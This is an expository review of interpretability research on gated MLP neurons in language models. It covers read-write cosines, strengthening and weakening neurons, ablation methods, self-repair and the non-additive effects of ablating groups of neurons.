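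As in GPT-2, the survey found almost no cosines close to 1 or −1. The "review" neuron has a cosine of 0.71, so only half of the squared length of its output weight lies along its input weight. Gerstner and Schütze infer that these neurons add related information instead of just amplifying what is already in the stream, so they prefer the word "enrichment" to "increase". For example, a neuron might read "Ireland" and write something closer to "Dublin". The inference is reasonable, but the cosine shows only that the other half lies in other directions. Determining whether that half represents something related to the input requires looking at individual neurons.

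### The stage hypothesis

Gerstner and Schütze explain the change over depth by linking it to the "stages of inference" in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), a proposal that different parts of a language model do different kinds of work. They match two of its stages to their classes, in a hypothesis they left untested:

- In *feature engineering*, early-middle layers build up richer representations of the words and entities in the text. Conditional enrichment neurons would do much of this work.
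- In *residual sharpening*, the last layers discard what the next prediction does not need. Depletion neurons would contribute to this.

The first match also draws on research by Mor Geva and colleagues into how language models recall facts. In their account, an early step adds related concepts to the subject's representation, so the position of a country's name comes to carry information about its capital or language. A neuron that reads one direction and writes a similar one seems suited to adding these related concepts.

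Some individual neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B fit the idea. One conditional enrichment neuron activates on "Egypt", has "Egypt" among the top tokens for all three weight vectors, and promotes the ending "ian", as in "Egyptian". Others activate on "Ireland", "Denmark" or "Thailand". Gerstner and Schütze say they noticed these neurons "for not very systematic reasons", for instance because they activated strongly on a particular name. The examples show that such neurons exist, but not how many of the 122,347 conditional enrichment neurons behave this way.

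The main support for the hypothesis is that cosines fall from positive to negative at about the depths where the model is supposed to move from one stage to the next. But many other properties also vary with depth, such as the length of the residual stream and how closely output weights match particular tokens, and any of these would line up with the stages too. The location of factual knowledge is itself uncertain. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* cites model-editing research that placed it in the MLP neurons of middle layers, and follow-up studies suggesting that it is spread across layers.

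The second match leaves some weakening neurons unexplained. The conditional depletion neurons in the middle layers of OLMo-1B are too early in the network to perform a final clean-up, and OLMo-7B has only 847 unconditional depletion neurons. A small class can still have a large effect, but the survey gives no reason to expect such an effect here.

### Twenty million tokens of activations

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze recorded the activations of OLMo-7B's neurons on about 20 million tokens from Dolma, the model's public training dataset. The tokens came from 45,734 texts of up to 1,024 tokens each. For every neuron, they counted how often each of the four sign combinations of gate value and input value occurred, and kept the average values and the 16 most extreme examples for each combination. The run took about five days on one GPU.

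*GLUScope* reports a "strong negative correlation" between a neuron's read-write cosine and how often its gate is open. Strengthening neurons tend to have closed gates, and weakening neurons tend to have open ones. The paper gives no coefficient, and the code printed in it computes the correlation only for layer 15 of 32. Within a single layer, differences in depth cannot produce the correlation. For the finding, *GLUScope* cites *Weakening neurons*, the follow-up to the 2025 survey. Dam and Gopalakrishnan list the follow-up as a 2026 conference paper with two further authors, AlQuabeh and Inui.

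Across the ten gated models in Dam and Gopalakrishnan's survey, the median read-write cosine and the share of closed gates have a correlation of 0.83. The sample is small and includes several Llama models, but the correlation has the same direction as in OLMo-7B. The very active neurons with nearly opposite weights that Gurnee and colleagues noticed in GPT-2 and Pythia also fit this pattern.

This correlation complicates the stage hypothesis, because a strengthening neuron whose gate is usually closed may on average weaken what it reads. Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the net effect of whole layers by adding a small random direction to an MLP's input and checking how much less the MLP then wrote along that direction, which they call damping. In the early and middle layers of the ten gated models, the damping averaged between 15% and 46% of the size of the added direction. On average, these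 MLPs therefore partly cancel what is added to their input, even though most of their neurons are strengthening.

The two researchers then split the damping by kind of neuron. In Llama-3.2-1B, the neurons classed as strengthening mostly weakened the added direction at the level of the layer. Those with closed gates reduced it by 47% of its size, while those with open gates amplified it by 3.4%. Weakening neurons and changes in the gate values made small contributions that account for the rest of the damping.

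But this is an average over random directions. Individual directions vary widely, and the MLPs amplify between a fifth and a third of them. A direction that represents a country could be among those if the gates of the relevant neurons open when the text mentions the country. The stage hypothesis could then still hold for the concepts a text is about, while the same neurons weaken nearly everything else. Testing this would require measuring the response to particular concept directions, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan note they did not do.

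### Double checking

Most neurons in the 12 models have reading weights that are close to perpendicular. Gerstner and Schütze argue that this helps a neuron detect a concept more precisely. A neuron whose reading weights point the same way can activate strongly on half of all possible inputs, whereas perpendicular weights make the gate value and the input value both positive on only a quarter of them. In this double checking, both weights still detect the same concept.

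Several of the paper's example neurons show double checking. The "well" neuron promotes "well" when its gate weight and input weight both detect that "well" is a likely continuation, as after "Oh". The "these" neuron promotes "these" when its two weights detect that the residual stream does not already predict "these" but does contain ideas such as "today" or "nowadays", which makes sense as the start of "these days".

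The two reading weights in each of these neurons count as perpendicular only because the threshold is a cosine of 0.5. Their cosines are 0.476 and 0.499, which correspond to angles of about 60 degrees and, in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, are roughly 30 times the standard deviation expected by chance. Weights this similar can detect the same concept simply because of their similarity. The "there" neuron is a better example of perpendicular weights detecting the same concept, because its reading weights have a cosine of −0.03 and both respond to words such as "here" that suggest a place is about to be mentioned.

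Perpendicular reading weights also need no special explanation, since random vectors in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Double checking would be more plausible if a neuron's two reading weights detected the same concept more often than the weights of two different neurons do. Gerstner and Schütze describe individual cases but don't make this comparison.

A weight vector may also represent several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) introduces ROTATE, a method that splits a neuron's gate weight into components, each linked to its own set of tokens. One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it has components for expressions of time, negation and terms from user-interface programming. To test each component, the experimenters had another language model write 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 neutral ones. For the components shown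 in the paper, the neuron's peak activations were significantly higher on the sentences meant to activate it.

For a neuron like this, the cosine between the gate weight and the output weight averages over unrelated concepts. If the output weight closely matches the gate weight's negation component but is unrelated to the other components, the overall cosine may well fall below 0.5. The neuron would then be classified as orthogonal output, or as conditional enrichment if its read-write cosine is high enough, even though on sentences with a negation it writes to the same direction that opened its gate.

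### The "again" neuron on real text

The neuron that sometimes reinforces "again" is 31.9634 (neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer of OLMo-7B). In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze examined it across the whole dataset. They reversed the signs of its input and output weights, which does not affect its behaviour. After the reversal, the output weight points towards "again", and both reading weights point away from "again".

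The cosine between the reading weights is +0.72. If the inputs were evenly spread, the activation would be positive on about three quarters of tokens, but the recorded activations are very different from this.

| Gate | Input value | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | negative | 67.7% | removes it | next word usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
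| closed | negative | 17.3% | adds it | "again" is the next word, or a plausible one |
| open | positive | 15% together with the row below | adds it | no obvious pattern |
| closed | positive | see above | removes it | no obvious pattern |

The activation is positive on at most 32% of tokens, less than half the share expected from the weights. One possible reason is that a component of the residual stream, present at nearly every token, pushes the gate value up and the input value down. The two would then usually have opposite signs, however similar their weights are. The gate is open on at least 67.7% of tokens, whereas most gates in the ten models above are closed most of the time. This fits the correlation between negative cosines and open gates.

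On two thirds of tokens, then, the neuron removes some of the "again" direction, as its class name suggests. In the 2025 paper, the two researchers guess that when the next word is "meanwhile" or "instead", the neuron is suppressing "again" as a similar but wrong alternative. In *GLUScope*, they describe these examples more cautiously, as a pattern with no obvious relation to "again".

The neuron's clearest behaviour is to reinforce "again" when both values are negative. The largest of these activations is only 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of its strongest activations would have left these examples out. Since Swish never goes below −0.278, an activation of 1.58 requires an input value of at least 5.7 in magnitude, so the direction the neuron reads was strongly present.

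The interpretation rests on the 16 most extreme cases, which may not be typical of the neuron. A share of 17.3% amounts to about 3.5 million tokens in the dataset, and "again" is a plausible next word after at most a small fraction of them. The neuron also adds a little of the "again" direction on the other millions of tokens, and nobody has reported whether this helps the prediction, harms it or makes no difference.

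The neuron is in the last layer, so only the final normalisation and the output layer come after it. When it adds "again", that word's score rises. *GLUScope* does not report by how much, or how often this changes the model's top prediction. For a neuron in layer 4, even the direction of the effect on the prediction would be uncertain.

Gerstner and Schütze also chose this neuron because they expected to be able to interpret it. They chose their six examples only from prediction and suppression neurons, which make up 0.5% of the neurons in OLMo-7B. For five of the classes, they took the neuron whose output weight most sharply singles out a few tokens, and for orthogonal output they took the clearest suppression neuron. All six neurons are in layers 28 to 31. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that their interpretations may not carry over to earlier layers or to neurons that respond to several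 unrelated things.

### Depth and firing rate

Strengthening neurons are most common in early-middle layers and tend to have closed gates, while weakening neurons are more common in later layers and tend to have open gates. If ablating the two kinds has different effects, the cause might therefore be depth or firing rate rather than the angle between the weights.

Ablating a weakening neuron could do more damage than ablating a strengthening neuron even if the read-write cosine had no influence on the damage. Suppose the damage depends only on how much a neuron writes on average. A weakening neuron has an open gate on 75% of tokens and a strengthening neuron on 20%. Both write 1 unit when the gate is open and 0.1 units when it is closed. The weakening neuron then writes 0.78 units on average and the strengthening neuron 0.28, so ablating the weakening neuron would do almost three times as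 much damage.

A neuron's depth could make the effect of ablating it larger or smaller. If the neuron is in an early layer, many later layers can compensate for its loss, but many also depend on its output. In the last layer, there are no later layers to do either, and the ablation acts almost directly on the next-token scores. Comparing conditional enrichment neurons in layer 8 with depletion neurons in layer 27 would therefore confound the effects of depth with any effect of the cosine.

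## How the choice of ablation changes the measured effect

A comparison of two groups of neurons could give different results under different ablation methods, even if the groups matched in depth and firing rate. Researchers replace the neurons' activations with zero, the mean, resampled values or optimised values.

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | What the rise in loss measures |
|---|---|---|
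| Zero | 0 | the value of everything the neuron writes |
| Mean | its average over many texts | the value of its variation from token to token |
| Resample | its activation on another, randomly chosen input | the same, plus the harm done by a misleading value |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest average loss | the least damage that any constant does |

*Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes replacing a component's activation with the constant that does the least average damage on a set of texts. On those texts, zero and mean ablation can't do less damage, because they also replace the activation with a constant. Resampling can't either, because its average damage is an average over many constants. Any damage that zero ablation does beyond this minimum comes from inserting an unsuitable value, not from losing information about the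 text. The drawback is that finding the constant requires a search, and the best value for one neuron may depend on which others are missing.

### Neurons that write a little at most tokens

Suppose a neuron's activation has mean μ and variance s² over many tokens. The average squared change in the activation is then μ² + s² under zero ablation, s² under mean ablation and 2s² under resampling. Zero ablation has the extra μ² because it removes the neuron's average contribution to the residual stream, which mean ablation keeps.

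The choice of ablation matters more for some neurons than for others. For example, a steady neuron might have an activation of −0.25 on half of all tokens and −0.15 on the rest, while a bursty neuron might have an activation of −0.2 on 90% of tokens and 5 on the other 10%.

| Typical change in activation (root mean square) | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady neuron | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
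| Bursty neuron | 1.59 | 1.56 | 2.21 |

A neuron with a steady activation adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every token, and the later layers were trained with that vector present. If zero ablation raises the loss a lot and mean ablation hardly raises it, the model depends on the constant vector but not on how the neuron's activation varies with the text.

For the bursty neuron, zero and mean ablation look similar overall, but they disturb different tokens. The neuron's mean activation is 0.32, so mean ablation reverses the direction of its write on the 90% of tokens where its activation is normally −0.2. This changes the activation on those tokens by 0.52, compared with 0.2 under zero ablation.

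Strengthening neurons usually have closed gates, so they make small writes on most tokens. These writes add up to a constant vector only if the neuron's input value usually has the same sign. If the input value varies around zero, the mean activation is also close to zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation have nearly the same effect. In both cases, mean ablation removes the neuron's contribution to damping, because a fixed write does not change with the residual stream.

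### How far the damage differs in practice

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared zero ablation, mean ablation, three kinds of resampling and "peak" ablation, which sets a neuron to its most common value. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons, which are the individual numbers an attention head produces before its output matrix is applied. The table gives their results for Mistral-7B on 100,000 tokens of text.

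| Ablation | Accuracy, 50% of neurons ablated | Loss, 50% ablated | Loss, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Peak | 51.3% | 2.35 | 6.45 |
| Mean | 49.7% | 2.43 | 6.87 |
| Zero | 48.0% | 2.49 | 6.75 |
| Resample from random characters | 27.0% | 4.52 | 12.71 |
| Resample from random tokens | 26.1% | 4.71 | 7.25 |
| Resample from generated text | 17.9% | 5.88 | 10.80 |

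With half of the neurons ablated, zero and mean ablation differ in loss by 0.06 nats, about as much as the results vary between random selections of neurons. Resampling raises the loss five to seven times as much as mean ablation does. Part of this gap probably comes from the unusual inputs that supplied the replacement values. In studies of particular tasks, researchers usually resample from a prompt with the same template.

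The close agreement between zero and mean ablation may not hold for MLP neurons. The activations of most attention neurons are spread symmetrically around zero, so their mean is close to zero. Pochinkov et al. left out MLP neurons because their activation function is biased towards positive values, which makes them harder to analyse.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated MLP neurons in models with 229,376 to 350,208 such neurons. For each of six tasks, they used attribution scores to pick out neurons that mattered on at least half of 1,000 examples. Setting a task's own neurons to zero lowered accuracy on that task far more than ablating the neurons picked for other tasks. They repeated their experiments with mean ablation and report that their conclusions still held. This suggests that comparisons between sets of neurons hold under both methods, though the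 size of each effect may still depend on the method.

### Self-repair

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) found an early example of self-repair in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", and a few attention heads called name movers copy the name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads did more of the copying.

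McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B and named it in the title of their paper, *The Hydra Effect*. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* calls Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) the most systematic study of the subject. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to LayerNorm's rescaling and another part to a few late MLP neurons that normally oppose an earlier head's output and do so less once that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

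Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the name movers in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, whose main results concern attention heads, not neurons. They measured the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. When they also froze eight known backup heads at their normal outputs, so that these could not respond to the ablation, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The plain ablation had therefore shown only a third of the damage.

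To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablated every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A known backup outranked another head in 94% of pairs, compared with 60% when they ranked heads by ablating them in the intact model only. With mean ablation instead of zero ablation, these figures were 97% and 75%, so the ranking from the intact model alone depended more on the kind of ablation.

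They also shrank the name movers' output in steps instead of removing it all at once. This was a separate run, so the margins differ slightly from those above.

| Share of name movers' output removed | Margin | Size of backup heads' output, relative to intact model | Margin lost by also ablating one backup head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
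| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

The backup heads respond by almost the same amount at every step. If they were inactive until the name movers failed, the values in the last two columns would stay flat at first and then jump.

### Is anything being repaired?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that later components respond to earlier ones in proportion to the signal they receive, with the same coefficient before and after the ablation, so ablation triggers no new behaviour. On this account, some later components counteract the signal, and removing the signal also removes their counteracting response, which looks like compensation.

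The experiments used four gated models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, the experimenters found one or two "core" MLP neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and the wrong verdict. They then set these neurons to a series of values. If a is the activation on a statement and a′ the activation on its partner, the value at dose λ is

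(a + a′)/2 + λ (a − a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's value unchanged, and a dose of −1 gives it the partner's value. At a dose of 0, the neuron carries no information about which of the two statements the model is processing.

Zero ablation can reverse or exaggerate a neuron's signal instead of removing it. The dose is the neuron's deviation from the pair's midpoint after ablation, divided by its deviation before, so a dose of 0 removes the signal and a dose of 1 leaves it unchanged. If a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner, the midpoint is 5, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −5 for the true statement and 5 for the false one. Mean ablation with a mean of 5 gives a dose of 0 for this pair, but for a pair with activations of 5.4 and 5.2, it gives the first statement a dose of −3.

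The experimenters measured how 81 later components, including some MLP neurons, contributed to the verdict at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose between −1 and 1. Of these, 52 shifted towards the right verdict as the core signal weakened, and 16 shifted away from it. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads the experimenters could test followed a line, and all seven counteracted the name movers.

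The findings of Gong and colleagues fit this account better than their description of the backups as "dormant" suggests. The backup heads already contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, and 1.68 after the ablation. The heads that were neither name movers nor documented backups changed about as much, with their combined contribution going from 0.77 against the right name to 0.39 in favour of it. Rescaling by normalisation played a minor part in both studies. The backup heads in GPT-2 small kept about 80% of the growth in their effects when normalisation was held fixed, and rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the true/false task.

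The evidence for a fixed coefficient is narrow, because it comes mostly from one true/false task, measured at a single token, and from components whose output weights clearly promote or suppress words about truth. The response also flattens beyond a dose of −1, and zero ablation may well fall in that range.

One would also expect a fixed response from the damping that Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured. If a later MLP cancels 30% of its input along some direction, ablating a neuron that writes 1 unit along that direction leaves the stream short by only 0.7 units. The later neurons still follow the same rule, but the ablated neuron seems to matter less than one would expect from the size of its write.

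Weights partly predict which components will respond. In the true/false task, the cosine between a core neuron's output weight and a later component's reading weights predicted how strongly that component responded, but not in which direction. The rank correlations were between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Unlike the read-write cosine, this cosine compares the weights of two different components.

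### A few units with enormous effects

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal wrecks a model. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their activations changed, and set them to zero one after another until perplexity on a short text rose tenfold. In 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 neurons.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
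|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The perplexity rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude reported in the paper's abstract occurred in Gemma-7B, not in the 72-billion-parameter model mentioned in the same sentence. Perplexity in the larger model rose by about three orders of magnitude, which is still enough to make its output meaningless.

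The units in this search are probably not gated neurons in the usual sense, because Qin and colleagues count 1.1 billion of them in Qwen2.5-72B, which has about 2.4 million gated neurons. They find most of the critical units in "down_proj", the matrix of output weights.

One of their control experiments is closer to ordinary neuron ablation. They set random units of "up_proj", which computes the input values, to zero. A gated neuron with an input value of zero has zero activation, so this amounts to zero ablation. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 100 random sets of each size.

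| Neurons ablated | Average perplexity | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.92 | |
| 10 | 17.92 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 18.31 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 112.8 | 191.4 |

For sets of 1,000, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so the damage must have varied greatly between sets. For example, the average and standard deviation would be the same if a fifth of the sets raised perplexity to about 500 and the rest left it near 18. A thousand neurons are less than 1% of this model's total, and the outcome presumably depends on whether a set includes a few particular neurons. Results for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct varied much less, with an average of 20.5 and a standard deviation of 0.35.

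Class averages are unreliable when effects are this uneven. Suppose two classes have 1,000 neurons each, and ablating any one neuron raises the loss by 0.001 nats, except for one neuron in the first class that raises it by 5 nats. The first class's average effect is then six times the second's because of that one neuron. One extreme neuron could also determine the result of a comparison between classes as small as OLMo-7B's enrichment and depletion classes.

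The neurons that matter also change from text to text. In Li and Subramani's experiments, only about 4% of the neurons that scored in the top 10% on a typical example did so on at least half of the task's examples.

Perplexity rises very nonlinearly as the critical units are scaled down. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations of the seven critical units raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6.1, reducing them to 30% raised it to 2,194, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. But when Qin and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations and kept their full size, perplexity rose only to 26. Performance evidently depends more on the size of these activations than on their sign, so zero ablation of such units reveals little about the direction in which they write.

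### Why single effects do not add up

Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B. The loss figures in the table follow from the perplexities.

| Units set to zero | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.92 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.12 to 18.48 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Any two | 18.98 to 19.68 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Any three | 22.69 to 24.85 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
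| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.39 |

The effects of ablating each of the four units alone add up to 0.09 nats, but the effect of ablating all four together is about 126 times as large. Any one of the four is apparently enough to keep the model working, so someone who ablated them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters much.

Attention heads show a similar but weaker pattern. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers and the eight backups together lowered the margin by 1.30, while the eleven separate effects add up to 0.67. Within each group, the joint effect was slightly smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

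If ablating two neurons separately raises the loss by L₁ and L₂, and ablating both raises it by L₁₂, their interaction is

L₁₂ − L₁ − L₂

The interaction is positive when either neuron can perform the same function without the other. It is negative when both neurons are steps in the same computation, because the first ablation has already disrupted that computation. For small changes in activation, the interaction is approximately the product of the two changes and the corresponding off-diagonal entry of H, the matrix of second derivatives that Zhang and Wang used.

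Interactions too small to detect in any one pair of neurons can dominate the effect of ablating a whole class, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. The 847 depletion neurons in OLMo-7B, for example, form 358,281 pairs. Groups of more than two neurons can also interact, as the four units in Llama-3.2-1B do.

Dividing the effect of ablating a whole class of neurons by the number of neurons in it does not give the average effect of ablating one of them alone. The result also depends on the size of the class. OLMo-7B has 144 times as many conditional enrichment neurons as depletion neurons, so ablating each whole class could cause very different damage per neuron, even if single neurons in the two classes had identical effects.

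## Ablating weakening and strengthening neurons

The follow-up, *Weakening neurons*, appeared in September 2026 and has been accepted at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The paper's title refers to the "outsize influence" of these neurons.

According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan's summary, the original paper found that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) describe how it sorts neurons. Neither summary gives the models, the intervention, the number of neurons, the control groups or the size of the effect. Judging whether the effect is "outsize" requires those details, which have to come from the original paper's tables. The algebra of gated neurons and experiments by other researchers do narrow down what the effect could be.

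### How the paper sorts neurons

According to Oh and colleagues, *Weakening neurons* compares the read-write cosine with that of mismatched pairs of weights from different neurons, instead of the fixed thresholds of 2025.

Using mismatched pairs as the baseline can put the dividing line much closer to zero. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, a neuron with a cosine of −0.05 is three standard deviations below the chance average, so it counts as weakening in a statistical sense. But only 0.25% of the squared length of its output weight lies along its input weight, compared with 25% for a neuron at −0.5, so it writes almost entirely in other directions.

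Dam and Gopalakrishnan take the terms "strengthening" and "weakening" from the 2026 paper but classify neurons by sign alone, which makes between 9% and 47% of neurons in the early and middle layers of their ten gated models weakening. Only 3.8% of all neurons in OLMo-7B meet the 2025 threshold of −0.5. These figures cover different models and layers, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that the two definitions must select very different groups of neurons. Even if ablating neurons below −0.5 had a strong effect, ablating all neurons below zero might not, because most of them are only slightly aligned.

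### What a weakening neuron does when its gate is closed

A closed gate reverses a neuron's action, so a weakening neuron with a closed gate adds more of the direction it reads. The effect that Dam and Gopalakrishnan mention therefore occurs when these neurons strengthen that direction, which is less common because their gates tend to be open.

A strong effect is surprising here because closed gates let little through. Swish never falls below −0.278, so with the gate closed, the activation is at most 0.278 times the input value in magnitude. An open gate lets through just as much at a gate value of only 0.45. For GELU, the limit is 0.170 and the matching open value is about 0.28. A neuron can therefore write a lot with its gate closed only if its input value is large.

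The angle between the two reading weights determines whether that can happen. If the weights are similar, say with the gate value always 0.72 times the input value, a very negative input value comes with a very negative gate value, at which Swish is close to zero again. If the weights are perpendicular, the gate value can stay near the bottom of the dip however large the input value gets.

| Reading weights | Input value | Gate value | Activation |
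|---|---|---|---|
| similar | −3.1 | −2.2 | 0.67 |
| similar | −8 | −5.8 | 0.14 |
| perpendicular | −3.1 | −1.28 | 0.86 |
| perpendicular | −8 | −1.28 | 2.22 |

In this example, the largest possible activation is 0.67 when the reading weights are similar, but there is no limit when they are perpendicular. Based on the weights, strong closed-gate effects should therefore come mainly from conditional depletion neurons, whose gate and input weights usually point in different directions, and less from plain depletion neurons. OLMo-7B has about 15 times as many conditional depletion neurons as plain ones.

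The "again" neuron is a partial exception. The cosine between its reading weights is 0.72, yet its closed-gate activations reach 1.58. Either its gate weight is much shorter than its input weight, or other components of the residual stream move its gate and input values apart.

### How much each class writes with its gate closed

Looking only at tokens where a neuron's gate is closed removes part of the confounding by firing rate, because how often the gate is open no longer matters directly.

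It still matters indirectly, because a gate that is usually open tends to be only slightly negative when it closes. The table compares a hypothetical weakening neuron whose gate is open on 75% of tokens with a strengthening neuron whose gate is open on 20%, assuming that both neurons' gate values are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. For each neuron, it gives the average gate value over closed-gate tokens and Swish at that value.

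| Standard deviation of gate values | Weakening neuron: average closed gate value | Swish | Strengthening neuron: average closed gate value | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | −0.21 | −1.2 | −0.28 |
| 3 | −1.8 | −0.26 | −3.6 | −0.10 |

If gate values vary little, the strengthening neuron writes more than the weakening neuron when their gates are closed. If gate values vary a lot, the strengthening neuron's gate is often so negative that almost nothing gets through, and the weakening neuron writes more than twice as much. In that case, weakening neurons could have a larger closed-gate effect because of the shape of Swish and the usual position of the gate, rather than because of the angle between w_in and w_out. To rule this out, one has to record how much the neurons write at the tokens in question.

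The measured effect also depends on which tokens it is averaged over. Suppose removing the closed-gate activations of either neuron raises the loss by 0.02 nats at the tokens where the gate is closed. Averaged over all tokens, the rise is 0.005 nats for the weakening neuron, whose gate is closed on a quarter of them, and 0.016 nats for the strengthening neuron. So "a strong effect when the gate value is negative" can mean a strong effect per affected token or a strong effect on the whole text, and a neuron whose gate rarely closes can have the first without the second.

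### Why a layer-wide measurement could miss it

Dam and Gopalakrishnan's own measurements seem to suggest the opposite. They measured how much the vector that one layer had written to the stream reduced the next MLP's write along that vector, then split this damping between four groups of neurons. In every gated model, closed strengthening neurons accounted for most or all of it. Open weakening neurons contributed between 0.015 and 0.115 of the length of the earlier write. The contribution of closed weakening neurons, which had the strong effect in the 2026 paper, stayed within 0.013 of zero.

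Both results can be right, because the averages cover only the layers from one-eighth to five-eighths of the way through each model, and weakening neurons are most common in the last few layers.

A neuron can also have a large effect on one direction but a negligible average effect across directions. If a closed weakening neuron in a 2,048-dimensional stream adds back half of whatever the stream contains along its input weight, the average change over the 2,047 directions at right angles to the stream is 0.5/2,047, or about 0.00024. An average change of 0.013 would require more than 50 such neurons in the same layer. In nine of the ten models, the damping of an earlier layer's write was within 9% of the damping of a random direction, so roughly the same estimate applies to such writes.

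Damping describes how an MLP responds to something in its input, so it does not measure a neuron's importance. Ablation removes the neuron's entire output, including any part that does not depend on that something. A neuron that boosts one word on the few tokens where that word is likely would hardly affect damping but could matter to the prediction.

The layer-wide result rules out the explanation that closed weakening neurons in the first half of the model, as a group, amplify much of what earlier layers write. If their influence is large, it must lie in later layers, in a few directions or in a few neurons.

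Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the closed side of the gate for both strengthening and weakening neurons, so the outcome cannot be attributed to either class alone. They were not trying to repeat the 2026 experiment.

### Outsize compared with what

By the 2025 thresholds, strengthening neurons in OLMo-7B outnumber weakening ones by about nine to one. If ablating either class raised the loss by the same amount, the two classes would be equally important to the model, but the average weakening neuron would account for about nine times as much of the increase as the average strengthening neuron. Weakening neurons would then have "outsize influence" only per neuron, not as a class. Ablating the same number of neurons from each class removes the need to divide by class size, although the effect of ablating each sample may still differ from the sum of its neurons' individual effects.

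Ablating weakening neurons one at a time could make each look less important than the group is. Oh and colleagues found that neurons within a layer come in pairs in which each reads a direction that the other writes to. The two act on overlapping directions, so if one is ablated, the other still performs part of its function. In the middle layers of their largest model, these pairs accounted for about two thirds of the symmetry in an MLP's response to its input. The rest came from individual neurons writing along the directions they read.

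Depth alone could produce a large difference between the classes. Oh and colleagues tracked what neurons write through the later layers of the models they trained. After four layers, what a neuron wrote had three-fifths of the strength it would have had if nothing counteracted it, and after twelve layers it had one-fifth. This decline was about the same for every kind of neuron they distinguished.

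If a weakening neuron in the last layer and a strengthening neuron twelve layers earlier each write one unit, the first write reaches the output at full strength and the second at a fifth of its strength. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the scores, so the direct effect of ablating the weakening neuron would be about 25 times as large. The early neuron may make up for some of this through later neurons that read its write, but a factor of this size is enough to explain much of the "outsize influence" without reference to cosines. Comparing neurons within the same layer would remove this factor.

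The effect might also come from a handful of neurons. Qin and colleagues report that the critical units in their models cluster in the outer layers, which include the late layers where weakening neurons are common, and that their search finds the same units whatever text they use. If one or two of these units are weakening neurons, repeating the experiment on new text would reproduce the result without showing that it holds for weakening neurons in general. Ablating neurons one at a time would reveal this, as would repeating the group ablation with the most influential neurons left intact.

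Alignment is unevenly distributed across neurons. In the largest model that Oh and colleagues trained, 133 to 471 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer (3% to 12%) account for half of the total strength of the link between reading and writing, measured as a sum of squares. So even if the damage from an ablation did depend on that link, a minority of the class would probably cause most of it.

### Weakening neurons in models without a gate

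The work by Oh and colleagues is the closest there is to an independent test of whether the direction of a neuron's write matters. They trained models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters on web text, with GELU and no gate, using three random seeds for each size. For every neuron, they computed

m = ū · w_out

where ū is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the residual stream, averaged over a set of texts. This gradient is the direction in which a small change to the stream raises the activation fastest. If m is negative, the neuron on average counteracts a change in what it reads. Unlike the read-write cosine, m grows with the lengths of the vectors and includes how the neuron behaves on real text.

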